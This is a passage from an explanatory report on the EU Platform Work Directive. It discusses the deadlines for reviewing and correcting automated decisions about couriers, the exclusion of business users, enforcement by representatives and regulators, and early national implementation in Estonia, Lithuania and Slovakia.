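The deadlines in Article 11 are poorly coordinated, because the platform may have to rectify a decision before its reply to a review request is due. Suppose the platform cuts the courier's pay on day 0 and she requests a review on day 10. The platform must reply within two weeks of receiving the request, by day 24. But if the decision is infringing, Article 11(3) requires the platform to rectify it within two weeks of adopting it, by day 14.

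| Day of the request | Reply due by | Correction due by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| 10 | Day 24 | Day 14 |
| 20 | Day 34 | Day 14, already past |

The gap is as long as the courier's delay in asking. She may lose part of the first two weeks through no fault of her own, because they start when the platform adopts the decision, which can be days before the money is missing.

Both limits are maximums, so the platform can meet both by replying within four days of her request. But if she asks on day 20, the platform has already missed the correction deadline, although it may not have known that anything was wrong.

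Article 11(3) can be read in at least three ways. Read literally, it requires the platform to find and correct its own infringements within two weeks of adopting the original decision, whether or not anyone complains. A second reading, easier on platforms, starts the two weeks when the review ends, but this conflicts with the article's wording. A third relies on recital 49 of the preamble, which keeps the two-week limit for replying to a request for review but says only that platforms should rectify decisions "without undue delay". Courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, but a recital cannot override an article that sets a definite deadline.

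The literal reading therefore seems strongest. It is demanding, but the platform chose to automate the decision and has the records to check it. The platform can still correct the decision after day 14, so it could not keep the €60 and offer her a smaller sum as compensation. It would owe her the €60 and possibly damages for the delay.

National legislators can settle the matter, because the Directive lets them adopt rules more favourable to workers. They could require platforms to reply by day 14 to anyone who requests a review in the first week or so, and to reply quickly, with immediate correction, to anyone who asks later. Counting the correction period from the date of the request would be riskier, because it would give platforms more time than the Directive allows. The official Estonian and Lithuanian summaries described below mention neither time limit.

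### Workers who count as businesses

Article 11 does not apply to "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediaries. These are, roughly, people or companies that sell goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary as part of their trade. The 2019 regulation's own rules on reasons and complaints apply instead. They require larger intermediaries to handle complaints within a reasonable time but do not set a two-week limit or require them to offer compensation.

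This exclusion could cover many self-employed workers, but its exact scope is unclear. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that one of Uber's services was a transport service and not merely an online intermediary. Drivers for a service like that may fall outside the 2019 regulation and so keep their rights under Article 11.

The Directive also requires member states to presume that a worker is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work. The platform must then prove otherwise. A courier who establishes that she is an employee gains holiday and sick pay, and the platform can no longer deny her a review under Article 11 by treating her as a business user.

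Business users keep their other rights under the Directive. An overseer can still override decisions about them, only a person may suspend them, and they can seek compensation under Article 18 if the platform breaks those rules.

### Representatives and regulators

A courier who loses €60 may not know that 299 others lost the same amount. The Directive requires platforms to provide a private channel through which workers can contact each other and their representatives, and prohibits platforms from monitoring it. Couriers could use it to discover a pattern that separate reviewers had missed. Where national law allows, a representative can also request reviews on their behalf, and unions and similar bodies can support several workers in one court case.

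At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives must take part and receive information on the evaluation, and they can argue for changes but cannot order them. If a platform relied on the evaluation alone, a fault that affected 40 couriers a week and began just after one evaluation could produce about 4,160 wrong decisions before the next. Daily oversight is supposed to catch such faults earlier.

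Representatives of self-employed workers have a smaller role, since they can obtain the information and request reviews only in matters of personal data protection. Nearly every automated decision about a courier uses her data, so this covers a good deal, but a platform could still dispute whether a particular question about pay is a data protection matter.

Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of Articles 7 to 11 of the EU Platform Work Directive. They can impose fines up to the GDPR's upper limit and use their existing powers to order changes to a system. They must cooperate with labour inspectorates and other national authorities where relevant. Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information, which would make it harder for the platform to refuse an explanation on the grounds of trade secrecy.

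### Four countries on time

Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, 3 December 2026). Haász (2026), on the Hungarian news site 444, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three on 1 December, presumably because the Lithuanian parliament voted only that day.

Haász adds that Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the Directive. France was still drafting its law, and its labour minister had said it would be late. Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft.

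Estonia wrote a separate Platform Work Act because most of the Directive's rights belong to everyone who works through a platform, and Estonia's employment contracts law does not cover people without an employment contract, according to the ministry's explanatory memorandum on the bill, Mäevere's *Platvormitöö seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (2026). Lithuania amended its Labour Code and related laws. Its parliament passed the Labour Code changes by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to a parliamentary press release carried by ELTA as *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*.

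| | Estonia | Lithuania |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate act | Changes to the Labour Code and related laws |
| Human involvement | Human oversight; no fully automated decisions that significantly harm a worker | Platforms must ensure proper human oversight of automated decisions |
| Explanation and review | Workers can ask for reasons and request a review | Workers can get more information on how automated systems affect them |
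| Compensation | Not in the memorandum's summary | Not in the press release |

The Estonian column describes the bill and the Lithuanian column describes a short press release, so the comparison reflects each government's choice of emphasis more than differences between the laws. The Directive requires both countries to provide for compensation. *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026), an article in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, confirms that the new Estonian law requires platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more ways to contest them.

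Estonia's bill also allows a union, or anyone with written authorisation from at least five workers, to act for self-employed couriers. According to the memorandum, the minimum is meant to avoid needless fragmentation. It seems low enough that a group of couriers with the same wrong deduction could reach it without a union.

Lithuania's new rules take effect in January, according to the news site 15min's *Nuo sausio*, although the Directive required national laws to be in force by 2 December. In Slovakia, platforms will have to report their activity to the National Labour Inspectorate and supply data on the number of workers and their income and hours, according to Teraz.sk's *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon* (2026).

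In countries that are late in implementing the Directive, a courier generally cannot enforce it directly against a private platform. She can still use Article 22 of the GDPR and existing labour law, and judges must interpret national law in line with the Directive where they can. In principle she could also sue her government for losses caused by its delay, but this is slow for a €60 claim. Simet and Bacciarelli, who work for Human Rights Watch, want the European Commission to promptly start proceedings against these countries. They note that the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for implementing the EU's whistleblower directive late.

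### What governments, platforms and unions wanted

Governments argued mostly about employment status and much less about human review. EUobserver reports that France led the opposition, joined by Germany, Estonia and Greece, and that the dispute centred on the presumption of employment. Estonia and Greece dropped their opposition after negotiators left the criteria for false self-employment to national authorities. Only Germany abstained in the final vote (De La Feld, 2024, *The EU directive on riders and digital workers passes its final hurdle*).

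Platforms had similar priorities. In 2024 Uber called for national laws that would protect workers while preserving "the independence they prefer", as Delano reported. In Estonia, Wolt objected that the draft seemed to presume an employment contract whenever platform work was paid (ERR News' *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*). By August 2026, Bolt and Wolt expected to carry on without serious changes, according to Деловые ведомости's *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026). ERR News' *Bolt* reports that the Estonian ministry also expected little effect on their business models. These forecasts concern the companies' business as a whole, so they do not show whether overseers at either company already have the authority that Article 10 requires.

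In June, Lithuania's government was divided over whether a person or software should set the price of a ride or delivery (Savickas, 2026, *Should algorithms dictate the price for gig workers?*). Laurynas Šedvydis, who chairs the parliament's human rights committee, said the final package went slightly beyond the EU minimum.

Unions worry about who will pay when a courier works for a subcontractor. An early Estonian draft let the platform and the intermediary agree who was responsible for the platform's legal duties, and made them jointly liable only if they had no agreement. The Estonian Trade Union Confederation, EAKL (2026), objected that a worker should be able to claim against both. The objection is strong, because otherwise the courier's compensation could depend on a contract she has never seen and on whether a small delivery firm has any money.

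Germany has a similar problem in food delivery. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support such a ban on subcontracted labour. Stawiska reports that unions have also warned that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. Under the Directive, however, implementing it is not a valid ground for reducing workers' protection.

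### Little evidence so far

It is too early to know whether the Directive works, because most countries have no law to study and the others have barely begun to apply theirs. There is some evidence that it is needed. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all respondents, were later cleared. The figures are self-reported and come from outside the EU, but they suggest that wrongful deactivation is common enough for a review to matter.

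Spain's earlier Riders' Law gives some reason for caution about enforcement. Researchers writing in Social Europe found that one company had responded with mostly cosmetic changes, and that after a year nobody had enforced a penalty against it. That law concerned employment status, which an inspector can check by visiting a depot and talking to couriers. Checking whether an overseer in another country is really free to override the software may be harder.

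The Commission must review the Directive by December 2029, paying particular attention to intermediaries and the presumption of employment. Article 17 requires platforms to give authorities and workers' representatives figures on how many people work for them and, on request, their average hours and income. It does not require figures on how many decisions overseers overrode, how many reviews succeeded or how much compensation platforms paid.
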